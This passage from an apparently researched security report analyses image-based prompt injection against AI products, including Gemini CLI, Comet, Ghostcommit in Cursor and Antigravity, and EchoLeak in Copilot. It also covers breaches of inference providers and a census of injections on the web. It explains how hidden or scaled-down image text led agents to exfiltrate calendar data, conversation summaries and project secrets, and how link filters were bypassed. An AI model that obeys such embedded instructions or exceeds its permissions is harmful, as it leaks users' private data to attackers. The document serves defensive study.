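| Shao and colleagues | White-box | Closed models not tested | Not tested | Not tested separately |

Yang and colleagues found the largest drops in attack success. On everyday photographs, images made on one version of MiniGPT-4 succeeded 90% to 100% of the time on five models. JPEG compression reduced this to 6% to 13%, and random resizing and padding reduced it to 5% to 25%, even though the researchers had designed the images to withstand scaling, blur and noise. The paper describes the protection from resizing as limited, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

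Ding and colleagues did not run such a test, but their images still worked after whatever processing the commercial services applied to them. They might not work if a social network compressed them first. The lack of testing also matters for protected photographs, since people would mostly post them on social networks.

Compression does not remove every attack. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compressed their ordinary altered pictures, MiniGPT-4's rate of positive answers fell from 44% to 23%, close to the 18% for unaltered pictures. When they used a patch instead, compression lowered the rate only from 54% to 52%. But the patch was plainly visible, so the attacker gave up the secrecy that distinguishes a perturbation from a written instruction.

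## Demonstrations against released AI products

A demonstration against a released product includes the safeguards and image processing that laboratory tests often leave out. A successful one shows that researchers could mislead that product in the version and with the settings they used. It does not show that any criminal uses the attack, or how often the attack works, because researchers seldom report failed attempts. Many of them sell security products or work for a competitor, which gives them a reason to describe a finding as new and serious.

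The risk to users from a demonstrated attack depends mostly on what they had to do for it to work and what the product had permission to read and do.

### A white square in 2023

Soon after OpenAI let GPT-4 users upload images, *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023) collected early attacks that people had posted online. The Decoder called Riley Goodside's the most striking. Goodside, whose post had made prompt injection public a year earlier, uploaded an image that looked like an empty white square but contained an instruction in off-white letters. When he asked what the image said, the model answered that it didn't know and added that the cosmetics chain Sephora had a 10% sale.

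Goodside's demonstration did no harm, since he was both the attacker and the user, and the only result was a false advertisement. It showed that a model can read text in a picture that looks blank to a person, so checking a picture by eye before uploading it is poor protection. Daniel Feldman tried something similar with a picture of a résumé. In a real attack of that kind, the attacker would be an applicant who hides the text, and the user would be an employer who gives the file to a model.

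Goodside's example is a single exchange with one early model. Nagaraja and colleagues later measured how often faint text works, and even their best combination failed in more than a third of attempts.

### Text that appears when a product shrinks the picture

Goodside's letters were in the full-size picture, and anyone who raised the contrast could have found them. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025), the security research and consulting firm Trail of Bits demonstrated an attack in which the instruction became visible only after the product resized the picture, so the model received a different image from the one the user saw.

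A small example shows how much resizing can remove. Take an image of 4 by 4 pixels, divide it into blocks of 2 by 2, and keep one pixel from each block:

4 × 4 = 16 pixels in the original

(4 ÷ 2) × (4 ÷ 2) = 4 pixels kept

16 − 4 = 12 pixels discarded

The user sees all 16 pixels and the model receives 4. With blocks of 4 by 4, the product would discard 15 of every 16 pixels. Most products blend neighbouring pixels instead of dropping them, but the smaller image still loses detail. Shrinking can also produce patterns that nobody notices in the original. For instance, the fine stripes of a shirt may turn into broad wavy bands on a small screen. Shrinking Trail of Bits' pictures made a written instruction appear.

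The main target was Gemini CLI, a Google assistant that programmers use by typing commands in a terminal. The researchers had connected it to Zapier, a service that lets one program operate others, including calendars and email. A user uploaded a harmless-looking picture. The terminal showed no preview of it, so the user could not see the reduced version. The model followed the instruction in that version and used Zapier to email the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker.

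Gemini CLI sent the email without the user's approval because Trail of Bits had used the default configuration for Zapier's connection, which approves every action automatically. The theft depended on that setting and on the user having given the assistant access to both a calendar and a way to send messages. Without those tools, a user might have received a strange answer but would not have lost calendar data in this way.

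Trail of Bits reports that image-scaling attacks also worked on Gemini's website and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, the agent product Genspark, and Vertex AI Studio, where Google's business customers try out models. It describes the stolen data in detail only for Gemini CLI. The Vertex AI Studio result is still troubling because the product showed users the full-size picture instead of the scaled-down version the model received, so even a careful user who checked the picture would have been falsely reassured.

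Products shrink images in different ways, which limits the attack. Trail of Bits had to work out each product's method before it could attack, so a picture prepared for one service may not work on another. But the company advises vendors against just looking for the safest resizing method, since the weakness is not confined to the common ones. It recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. Where a product has to shrink an image, it should show the user exactly what the model receives. A preview helps a person who uploads one picture, but it does little for an agent that collects images from the web unattended. For such agents, the more useful recommendation is that text in an image should never be able to start a sensitive action without the user's explicit approval.

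SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* points out that earlier researchers had already used image resizing to make image classifiers go wrong. Trail of Bits used it for prompt injection in products that can act on what they read. Its post contains no reply from Google and mentions no fix. The reading tests in *Know When to Zoom* suggest that Google's service was still shrinking large images in 2026, so the condition for the attack may remain, although those tests did not try the attack.

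### Faint text in a browser's screenshots

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in assistant that lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib describe a page with an instruction in text so faint that a reader would probably miss it. When the user took a screenshot, the assistant treated the text as a command and misused its browser tools.

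The user had to visit the page and take the screenshot, which is ordinary in Comet. An assistant in a browser acts with the user's own logins, so it may be able to open their email, bank account or company files. The same-origin policy in browsers normally prevents one website from reading another's data, but Chaikin and Sahib argue that it becomes irrelevant when an assistant can visit both sites on the user's behalf. They warn that attacks on AI browsers in general could lead to theft of money and private data, but they do not report that anyone suffered such losses.

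Chaikin and Sahib think Comet may have failed because it runs text-recognition software on the screenshot and gives the model the extracted words together with the user's question, without marking which is which. They can't confirm this because Comet's code is not public. If they are right, the attacker's words existed as ordinary text before the model received them, and Perplexity could have labelled or checked them then. If the model instead reads the pixels directly, Perplexity would have to add a text-extraction step to get text it could check.

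The same post reports a simpler failure in Fellou, another AI browser. Fellou resisted hidden instructions to some degree but treated a page's visible text as trusted input. The attack only required the user to ask the assistant to go to the attacker's site, because the browser then sent the page's content to the model even if the user hadn't asked for a summary. A vendor that concentrates on detecting hidden text can therefore miss attacks that use visible text.

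Chaikin and Sahib told Fellou about its flaw on 20 August 2025. They reported the Comet flaw to Perplexity on 1 October and published it on 21 October. They record no reply or fix from either company. Both researchers work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was planning its own assistant for more than 100 million users, so there is reason to read their comparisons with care. However, their warning covers all browsing with such assistants, which they call "inherently dangerous" until the designs improve.

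### InkJect

In July 2026 DeepKeep, a security company that sells defences for AI systems, announced InkJect, which it called a new class of visual prompt injection. According to IT-Online, the attack hides instructions in images that models process during normal work, and the models then carry out unauthorised actions without alerting the user. The models named are OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.5. ThreatCluster's *DeepKeep Reveals InkJect* (2026) traces the news to a press release and dates it to 1 July.

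As described here, the attack does what Goodside's white square did in 2023, so "new class" is a strong claim. Any novelty would have to be in how DeepKeep hides the instruction or how reliably the models follow it. The list of models is useful because it covers two developers and several recent versions. It includes Opus 4.5, although Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February. Ding and colleagues' hidden sentences had almost always failed on Claude 4.5, so if DeepKeep's attack works on Opus 4.5, resistance to one way of hiding text is not good evidence of resistance to others.

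However, what an attacker could steal depends on the application around the model, so an operator can't determine it from a list of models. Another demonstration that month showed this.

### An instruction in a picture that reviewers skipped

Programmers usually propose changes to a shared project through a pull request, which other people review before the changes become part of the project. Many teams now have an AI tool review the changes as well. The ASSET Research Group, an academic team, looked for an instruction that would pass both kinds of review and named the result Ghostcommit. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) explains it.

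The attacker's pull request contained a PNG image and a text file of project instructions for coding assistants. The text file looked harmless and referred the assistant to the image. The image contained an instruction to read the file where the project keeps its passwords and keys, and to copy the contents into the program's code in disguised form. Nothing happened when the project accepted the change. Later, when a developer asked a coding assistant to do a routine task, the assistant read the text file, opened the image and followed the instruction. If the developer then published the new code, the attacker could recover the secrets from it.

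The attack therefore required someone to accept the pull request and someone to give the assistant a task, both ordinary actions. The assistant also needed permission to read the secrets and write code, which many developers routinely grant. In one test, according to Rankiteo's *'Ghostcommit' hides prompt injection in images to fool AI agents, steal secrets*, the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, wrote the entire secrets file into the code as a list of 311 numbers. Tools that search code for leaked passwords did not detect the secrets.

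The attack worked even with the picture's text visible, because people who review code tend not to open images and some review tools don't either. Rankiteo reports that the AI reviewer CodeRabbit ignored image files by default. An image with text openly labeling it a malicious prompt injection still passed review.

ASSET also tried the attack with the instruction in plain text. Cyber Security News reports in *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images* that CodeRabbit and Cursor's reviewer, Bugbot, both flagged that version as a high-severity problem before anyone could accept it. This comparison is more informative than most demonstrations, which show only the attack that worked. But it doesn't isolate the effect of using an image, because the later version also split the instruction between a text file and an image. The image that described itself as malicious is better evidence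 that the reviewers were not examining images.

Claude Sonnet leaked the secrets when it ran in two coding tools, Cursor and Google's Antigravity. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the same model read the same material and refused, explaining that sending out secrets would be inappropriate. Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tried. Cao and colleagues had seen a similar difference between two kinds of software running Claude Sonnet 3.7, but they had used different test cases for each. In the coding tool comparison, the model and the attack stayed the same, so the difference must come from the software around the model or from chance.

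Malwarebytes concludes that the attack depends more on the coding tool and its permissions than on the model. That is reasonable, but the refusal in Claude Code came from the model's own judgement. Claude Code may have given the model instructions that made it more cautious, or presented the image in a way that made the request look less like a project rule. ASSET's comparison does not show which. This matters to companies choosing a coding assistant, because a model's good safety result may not carry over to another company's tool that uses it. Malwarebytes reports no response from the makers of Cursor or Antigravity.

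### An image link that carried data out

In the demonstrations so far, an image carried the instruction to the model. An image link can also leak private data if the model writes the data into the link and the chat window then loads the image.

Willison's 2023 collection includes a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. After a private conversation with GPT-4V, Rehberger uploaded a cartoon of a robot with text in its speech bubbles. The model followed the instructions in the text, summarised the conversation and put the summary into an image link, and the summary arrived in the logs of Rehberger's server. Rehberger had told OpenAI in April about the underlying weakness. Willison had assumed that OpenAI would block such links and was surprised that the attack still worked in October.

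EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public on 11 June 2025, sent data out by the same route but required much less action from the victim. Copilot is the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Although only a company's employees can use its Copilot, the assistant can read email from anyone. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account. Ravia led the research at Aim Labs, part of the start-up Aim Security, which sold protection against such attacks.

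The attack began with an email to an employee. Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions let the email through because its text could pass for directions to the recipient. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot searched the employee's messages and files for relevant material, found the email and gave it to the model. The model followed the email's instructions, picked out something sensitive from its context and wrote it into an image link.

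Two further protections should have stopped the data from leaving. One removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing a link. The chat window displayed a form the filter had missed as an image. This mismatch resembles the parser differentials in vLLM's link checks.

The other protection was a rule in the web page that let the browser load pictures only from approved addresses, most of which belonged to Microsoft. One approved Microsoft service would fetch material from other addresses on request, so the browser contacted that service, which then contacted the attacker. An allowlist gives little protection if a service on it will forward requests to any address. Operators who limit where an inference server can connect have to consider the same problem.

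Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, called this the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning that the victim never has to open the email or click a link. The employee still had to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email. Ravia reports that the test email came up for questions on various topics but gives no figure for how often.

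Copilot had access to the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the attack could expose only the data in the model's context, which included the conversation so far, the material Copilot had fetched for it, and details such as the names of the user and the company. The demonstration threatened confidentiality, because it let an outsider read the data. Ravia says that the attack completely compromised Copilot's "data integrity", but integrity concerns whether someone can alter data.

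Aim's two accounts also disagree on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Labs' shorter page says that companies could label sensitive data to restrict its use, or configure Copilot to ignore email from outside. If the shorter page is right, ignoring outside email would have blocked this attack at the start, but Copilot could then not have helped with messages from customers and suppliers.

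Ravia proposes a narrower term for this failure, "LLM scope violation", in which material from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia compares this to a program with few rights getting a more privileged program to act for it. Ravia argues that precise names lead to precise defences, as when programmers developed a specific protection against one kind of buffer overflow after distinguishing it from the rest. The term identifies the step a defender would want to prevent, but applying it is harder, because an employee who asks Copilot to compare a supplier's email with an internal budget wants the model to combine these two kinds of material.

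Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, has a severity score of 9.3. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that customers did not need to do anything. Microsoft runs Copilot itself, so it could fix the service for everyone at once, whereas each operator of vLLM has to install a new release. Microsoft is also best placed to look for signs of past attacks, and outsiders have little means of checking what it reports.

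Reddy and Gujral later used the title of their paper, *EchoLeak*, to describe the flaw as the first "real-world" zero-click prompt injection exploit. That is accurate if "real-world" means an attack on a product that companies were using, but not if it means that anyone attacked a real company. Rehberger had already extracted a private conversation from a released product, so Ravia's claim that EchoLeak was the first practical attack on a language-model application is too strong. EchoLeak was distinctive because the victim did not have to upload, open or visit anything from the attacker.

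### How the vendors responded

The table leaves out Goodside's white square, which took nothing from anyone, and InkJect, which DeepKeep announced as a weakness in models.

| Product and researchers | What the user did | What the product could reach | Result | Vendor's reported response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, Rehberger | Uploaded a picture | The current conversation | Summary sent to an outside server | Partial fix in December 2023 |
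| Microsoft 365 Copilot, Aim Labs | Asked Copilot a question | Email, files and chats | Data sent to an outside server | Repaired by May 2025 |
| Gemini CLI, Trail of Bits | Uploaded a picture | Calendar and email, with automatic approval | Calendar data emailed out | None |
| Comet, Chaikin and Sahib | Took a screenshot | Sites where the user was logged in | Assistant misused its browser tools | None |
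| Cursor and Antigravity, ASSET | Accepted a change, then requested a task | Project files, including secrets | Secrets written into the code | None |

A "None" in the last column means that the accounts cited above report no response. The product may no longer be vulnerable, since vendors can change a hosted service without announcing it and researchers may never update their posts. Researchers also gave vendors very different amounts of time to reply. Aim Labs waited about five months before publishing and could report a fix, while Chaikin and Sahib published the Comet flaw after 20 days.

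EchoLeak is the only one of these that came with a CVE. The accounts by Trail of Bits, Chaikin and Sahib, and Malwarebytes give none, so a security team that relies on vulnerability databases could easily miss all three. One difficulty is deciding what a CVE record should describe. Microsoft could name specific faults in its link filter and list of approved addresses, and could repair them without making the model better at ignoring instructions in an email. In Comet and Cursor, much of the fault was that the model obeyed text it should only have read, and no model version can be listed as the one that fixes this.

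## Image exploits and inference-server breaches seen in real attacks

Criminals and spyware makers have used malicious images against websites and phones for at least ten years. Attackers have also broken into several companies that run AI models, most of them in autumn 2026. But as of early December 2026, no public report confirms that anyone has broken into an inference server with a malicious image.

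### Malicious images against ordinary software

On 3 May 2016, researchers disclosed ImageTragick (CVE-2016-3714), a flaw in ImageMagick, which many websites used to resize uploaded pictures. ImageMagick used other programs to handle some file formats and did not properly check the text it passed to them, so a malicious upload could make the web server run an attacker's commands. Within days, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw attackers trying this. Many only tested whether a site was vulnerable, while others tried to take control of the server. Cloudflare said at the time that it knew of no site where an attacker had succeeded.

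CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws for which it has evidence of exploitation. It added ImageTragick in September 2024, more than eight years after Cloudflare saw the first attempts, so a flaw's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence that nobody has exploited it. Some large companies were slow to remove the flaw. In October 2016 the researcher Andrey Leonov found that Facebook was still exposed, and the company paid him a $40,000 reward.

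ImageTragick is the closest precedent for an attack on an inference server, because the target was a server that automatically processed pictures from strangers. Most of the later cases involve phones.

The WebP flaw, CVE-2023-4863, was a memory overflow in libwebp, a library that decodes Google's WebP image format. Google fixed it in the Chrome browser on 11 September 2023 and said an exploit already existed. Four days earlier, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had reported an attack on the iPhone of an employee of a Washington-based civil society organisation. The attacker used malicious images sent by iMessage to install Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. The victim did not have to open anything. Apple and Google published separate vulnerability records, but security researchers concluded that both companies had most likely fixed the same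 bug.

On 20 August 2025, Apple patched CVE-2025-43300, a flaw in ImageIO, the part of its operating systems that reads images. Apple said it knew of a report that someone may have used the flaw in an extremely sophisticated attack on specific people, and CISA added it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue the next day. WhatsApp later said attackers may have combined it with a WhatsApp flaw that could make a victim's device process content from an address the attacker chose. WhatsApp warned fewer than 200 users, and neither company named the attacker.

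While looking for samples of the Apple attack, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, found malicious image files made for Samsung Galaxy phones. The files exploited CVE-2025-21042, a flaw in Samsung's image library, to install spyware that Unit 42 named LANDFALL. The spyware could record through the microphone, track the phone's location, and copy photos, contacts and call logs. Unit 42 identified possible targets in Iraq, Iran, Turkey and Morocco. The oldest known sample dates from July 2024, so the attacks had gone on for months before Samsung fixed the flaw in April 2025. Unit 42 published its account that November, and CISA listed the flaw as exploited a few days later.

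Of these four cases, only the libwebp one involves a library that serving software also uses, as far as public records show. According to MITRE's record of vLLM's decoder flaw, vLLM opens images with PIL, the Python imaging library now maintained as Pillow, and the faulty decoder is in OpenCV and FFmpeg. The standard packages of both Pillow and OpenCV included a copy of libwebp, and both projects released updates after Google's announcement. vLLM began accepting images only in 2024, so an operator who installed current packages then would have had the repaired copy. ImageIO comes only with Apple's systems and the faulty Samsung library only with Samsung's phones, whereas large inference services generally run on Linux.

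The phone exploits therefore would not work against an inference server, but inference servers can have the same kind of bug. vLLM's decoder flaw is also a memory overflow that an attacker triggers with a media file. The phone attacks show that well-funded attackers can turn such a bug into a working exploit, and will do so when the target is valuable enough.

### Programs concealed in pictures

In the attacks above, the image exploits a bug in the program that opens it. Criminals more often use an image only to carry malware past a filter, and they need another program to extract the malware.

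The security company Huntress described a campaign of this sort in November 2025. A web page imitated a Windows update screen and persuaded visitors to paste and run a command on their computers. The command started a chain of programs, one of which rebuilt hidden code from the colour values of a PNG image. The result was password-stealing software. The attacker hid the code in an image because images look less suspicious than programs and may not match any known antivirus signature.

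A picture has plenty of room for this. An image of 448 by 448 pixels has three colour values per pixel, and changing each value by at most 1 is enough to store one bit, which nobody would see:

448 × 448 × 3 = 602,112 bits

602,112 ÷ 8 = 75,264 bytes

That is about 75 kilobytes, enough for a small program. An inference server never reassembles those bits into a program, and resizing the image usually scrambles them. Some attackers instead put the hidden program after the end of the picture data, where a working decoder stops and ignores the rest.

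LANDFALL's image files both exploited the Samsung decoder and contained the spyware's components, which the exploit extracted and ran. Without the decoder flaw, the components would have stayed inside the image files. Concealed malware therefore poses little risk to a model server whose decoders are up to date, but a service that stores original uploads and lets other people download them should still scan the files.

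### The breach at NEAR AI

NEAR AI runs open models for customers who want their requests kept private. In November 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of the company's inference servers. The intruder could have watched customers' requests on 8 November, and NEAR AI published its *Security Incident Report* (2026) the next day.

The attacker moved from the server into other parts of NEAR AI's infrastructure. In an internal system behind Private Chat, a product the company had already retired, the attacker downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users, along with the plan and balance for some accounts. The attacker also reached 18 AI agents on an older system and took their chat histories, settings and logs. Logs exposed two customers' API keys. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had opened stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files.

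On 8 November, the attacker could also have read requests while the server was processing them, including those in the company's confidential mode. That mode uses confidential computing, in which the processor isolates a program and its data so that even the company operating the machine cannot see them. The hardware also signs a certificate identifying the isolated code, which a customer can check before sending anything.

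This protects a request from someone outside the isolated area. But SGLang runs inside it and has to process the decrypted request, so an attacker who controls SGLang can read the request too. The certificate didn't help either, because it proves which code is running, not that the code is free of bugs. NEAR AI acknowledges this in its report. The 18 agents had no such protection because the older system ran outside the confidential environment.

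NEAR AI ended the intruder's sessions, replaced its credentials, took Private Chat offline and installed a fix on all its inference servers. It also reported the flaw to the SGLang project. According to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026), the company had not given a CVE number or said which versions of SGLang were affected, so other operators could not tell from its report whether they were exposed. CERT/CC had published six unpatched SGLang flaws in July, and NEAR AI did not say in its account whether this was one of them. It also had not said whether it had contacted the people whose requests passed through the server that day. Those people may include users of Leo, the Brave browser's assistant, because Brave runs some of Leo's chats on NEAR AI's confidential servers.

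NEAR AI did not say what input triggered the flaw, so its report gives no basis for calling this an image attack. A more detailed account, Miller's (2026) *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, suggests it was not one. Miller traced the attack to an SGLang function that lets an administrator update a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The function can run code contained in the data it receives, so SGLang's developers intended operators to protect it with an administrator password, but NEAR AI had not set one. The only remaining barrier was the company's own proxy, which passes outside requests to SGLang, and a bug in the proxy let the attacker's request through. Miller dates the intrusion to between 6 and 8 November.

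This account changes who is responsible for the attack. In its report, NEAR AI blames a vulnerability in SGLang and mentions neither the missing password nor the proxy. Miller's account is easier to check because it links to NEAR AI's public configuration files and to the code change that followed the attack. If Miller is right, patching an image decoder would not have prevented the attack.

The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had found part of the problem before the breach. It had been publishing reviews of NEAR AI's software since July. In August it noted that SGLang's administrative functions needed no password, and in September it added that only the proxy protected them. It did not notice that one of those functions could run code, or that the proxy had a bug.

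### Other attacks on AI infrastructure

On 26 August, Microsoft (2026) described three more compromises. The best documented involved LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to model providers. The gateway holds the keys for all those providers, which makes it attractive to attackers. The attacker ran commands through the gateway, copied its passwords and keys, and used one of them to open the database where LiteLLM stores records of models and customers' keys. The attacker also prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency and removed other criminals' mining software from it.

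Microsoft thinks the attacker probably combined two known flaws unrelated to images, one that allowed commands to run and another that weakened the login check.

The second target was Kestra, a program for scheduling automated tasks. Microsoft has high confidence that the attacker broke in through a flaw that let them skip the login. The attacker then created a task that mined cryptocurrency.

The third case, an attack on RAGFlow, is harder to classify. RAGFlow processes documents so that a model can answer questions about them. Its server first fetched an address supplied by the attacker, which resembles the probing of LMDeploy through image links. Several days later the attacker ran code on the server and altered RAGFlow to copy any provider keys that users entered. Microsoft could not determine which flaw made this possible, but it lists four candidates. One is in a component that parses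 documents, so a malicious document may have played a part, although that flaw concerns where the parser writes files, not how it decodes images.

The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) describes a campaign against universities in East Asia that began on 8 September and lasted about 48 hours. A suspected Chinese group gave AI agents a list of addresses and told them to gain control of the machines. The agents discovered an unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a program that doctors and researchers use to mark up medical scans, and exploited it in about 11 minutes. The flaw let anyone who could reach the server write files outside the folder meant for scans. In a later session, the agents used it to plant a program, then made the server start a training job that ran the program with full administrator rights. Nothing in the account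 suggests that the agents sent a malicious scan. CISA added the flaw, CVE-2026-133968, to its catalogue on 23 November.

*MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers also exploited a request-forgery flaw in MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects, to steal cloud credentials.

Fireworks AI, which sells inference as a service to more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October. In the first, the intruder used the company's internal credentials, according to David (2026) in *Fireworks AI Breach*. The second came through an outside cloud provider that hosted its development machines, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. The breaches also affected Fireworks' customers. David reports that an intruder opened a store of coding-agent records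 using a key that the software company Cursor had given Fireworks. Some of those records contained passwords or keys, which led to a tampered extension in Cursor's copy of an extension marketplace.

An intruder at Prime Intellect, another provider, replaced the DeepSeek model on part of the service behind one endpoint with a copy altered to stop refusing harmful requests. The copy ran for about 53 hours from 8 November. It performed as well as the original on tests of ability, so customers would have had trouble noticing. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful prompts, refusals fell from 98 to 1. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* does not explain how the intruder got in.

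The security company Dragos found three more breached providers. Between July and November, it sent about two million prompts containing unique web links and passwords, then watched for anyone who used them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that none of the three providers had known about the theft, although the earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest breach, the thief obtained prompts that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos concludes that the thief was copying requests as they arrived. Miller identifies one of the three as Phala, which sells confidential inference, and writes that the attacker entered through its monitoring dashboard. The breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the confidential protection.

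| Target | How the attacker got in | Evidence that an image or document was involved |
|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI | Unprotected SGLang function, reached through a proxy bug (Miller's account) | None |
| LiteLLM gateway | Probably two known flaws in the exposed gateway | None |
| Kestra | Flaw that bypassed the login | None |
| RAGFlow | Undetermined | One of four candidate flaws is in a document parser |
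| MONAI Label | Flaw that let outsiders write files to the server | None |
| Fireworks AI | Internal credentials, then an outside cloud provider | None |
| Prime Intellect | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| Phala | Monitoring dashboard | None |

### How much the lack of a confirmed case means

The flaw in vLLM's decoder is the one most likely to lead to an image or video attack on an inference server. Orca Security lists no confirmed exploitation of it, even though technical details are public. This may be because attackers have had easier options. An exploit for a memory overflow takes skill to build and may fail on a slightly different version of the software. The attackers in the table mostly used credentials, open administrative functions or missing login checks, which work more reliably. As operators close those routes, decoders may become more attractive targets.

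The other explanation is that such attacks have happened and nobody has reported them. Three providers had thieves on their systems without knowing it, and Prime Intellect knew of an intruder but did not publish how the intruder got in. A failed exploit usually just crashes the server, and an operator may restart it without checking which file caused the crash. Nobody described LANDFALL for sixteen months, even though it targeted phones, which far more researchers study than inference servers.

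Decoy servers could help decide between these explanations, but the published results are not a good test. In *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, Wiz reports that attackers ran code through exposed tool servers, injected prompts blindly and stole credentials from memory on its decoys. None of these three patterns targets a media decoder. However, the decoys that Wiz names imitate gateways, agent builders, databases and the model runner Ollama, not vLLM or SGLang, so an attacker with an exploit for vLLM's video decoder would have had no reason to use it on them.

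## Injected instructions found on websites and in email

Anyone can search public web pages for injected instructions, whereas a break-in at an inference provider usually becomes public only if the victim reports it or a researcher happens to discover it. In 2026, several groups searched for such instructions and found thousands of pages with text meant to redirect AI models, as well as a few scams and a phishing campaign. None of them documented an attack that had worked on a real victim, and none found an instruction inside an image file.

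### How researchers look for injections

The cheapest way to find injected instructions on websites is to search an existing copy of the web. Common Crawl, a public archive, publishes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion pages each month, which researchers can search for phrases common in injections. Most matches are false alarms, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. A crawl also misses pages behind a login, sites that block crawlers, and sites that show an injection only to visitors they detect as AI agents.

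Security companies also search the web pages and emails that pass through their products, including private messages and short-lived scam sites that no crawler would reach. But they see only their own customers' traffic and seldom say how much of it they examined, so a rate can't be calculated from their cases. Hidden text in an email is also a poor sign of injection, because it may be there to fool mail filters rather than to give a model instructions. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) reports that Barracuda, which sells email security, detected more than a million phishing attacks padded with harmless hidden text to fool filters.

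Other analysts read criminal forums. An advertisement there is evidence that someone hopes to sell a tool, but not that the tool works or that anyone has used it.

The published searches mostly looked for text, so they had little chance of finding an instruction held in an image's pixels.

### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

The most detailed count is by Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, who searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot. Khodayari (2026) presented the results in a talk of the same name on 24 September. The researchers collected known injection phrases, generated variants to reach a list of 3,963, and looked for them on 1.2 billion addresses across 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They got 27,860 matches. After checking, they kept 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages:

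9,676 ÷ 1,200,000,000 ≈ 8 pages per million

Those pages belonged to only 285 hosts, because an instruction added to a site's template appears on every page that uses it. The researchers call their count a lower bound, since a list of phrases misses disguised instructions and those in most other languages. However, one of their rules could inflate the count. They accepted every match in an HTTP header, the lines of information a web server sends ahead of the page, without checking its context. They reasoned that such phrases have no ordinary use there.

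They found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. They searched those services directly for the injection phrases, so these cases add variety but cannot be used to estimate how common injections are. The table covers all 15,387 injections. The shares add up to more than 100% because one injection can have several aims.

| Aim | Injections | Share |
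|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model, mostly by making it output nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% |
| Expose a visitor as an AI | 3,096 | 20% |
| Replace the model's task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, which is debatable. Site operators wrote 78% of all the injections themselves, and the usual target was software that copies web pages in bulk. The most common template, used 3,504 times, asked the model for random numbers. A site owner who adds it may only want to make the copied text less useful. Some employers put instructions in application forms to catch applicants who use AI, similar to OWASP's job advertisement scenario. The clearest attacks are the 13 attempts at theft and the 157 injections,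 counted under disruption, that contained harmful commands, such as to delete a database.

Fifty-four templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and 99% directed the model to drop its task and do something else. About 70% were in places a browser never displays, such as headers, comments and metadata. The other 4,608 were in the body of a page. When the researchers revisited those pages in January 2026, they could still find 2,939 of the injections, of which only 236 were visible to a visitor. The rest were in tiny or background-coloured text, or something on the page covered them.

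Many had been there a long time. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection.

### Whether models obeyed what was on those pages

Khodayari and colleagues then picked 100 different injections and had 13 models summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

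When the researchers reduced a page to plain text, the models followed the injected instructions 3.9% of the time, and the small models 8%. With the page's full HTML, the rate was 1.1%. The HTML shows that a passage is invisible or sits in a comment, which is a reason to distrust it, and plain text removes these clues. Failed runs also explain part of the difference. HTML pages are long, and 20% of those runs ended in an error, often because the page exceeded the model's input limit.

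In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway, for instance by switching to German. An operator therefore can't treat a warning in the output as proof that the attack failed.

These are laboratory results for a single task. The models had no tools, so obeying meant only a spoiled summary.

### Scans by Google and Palo Alto Networks

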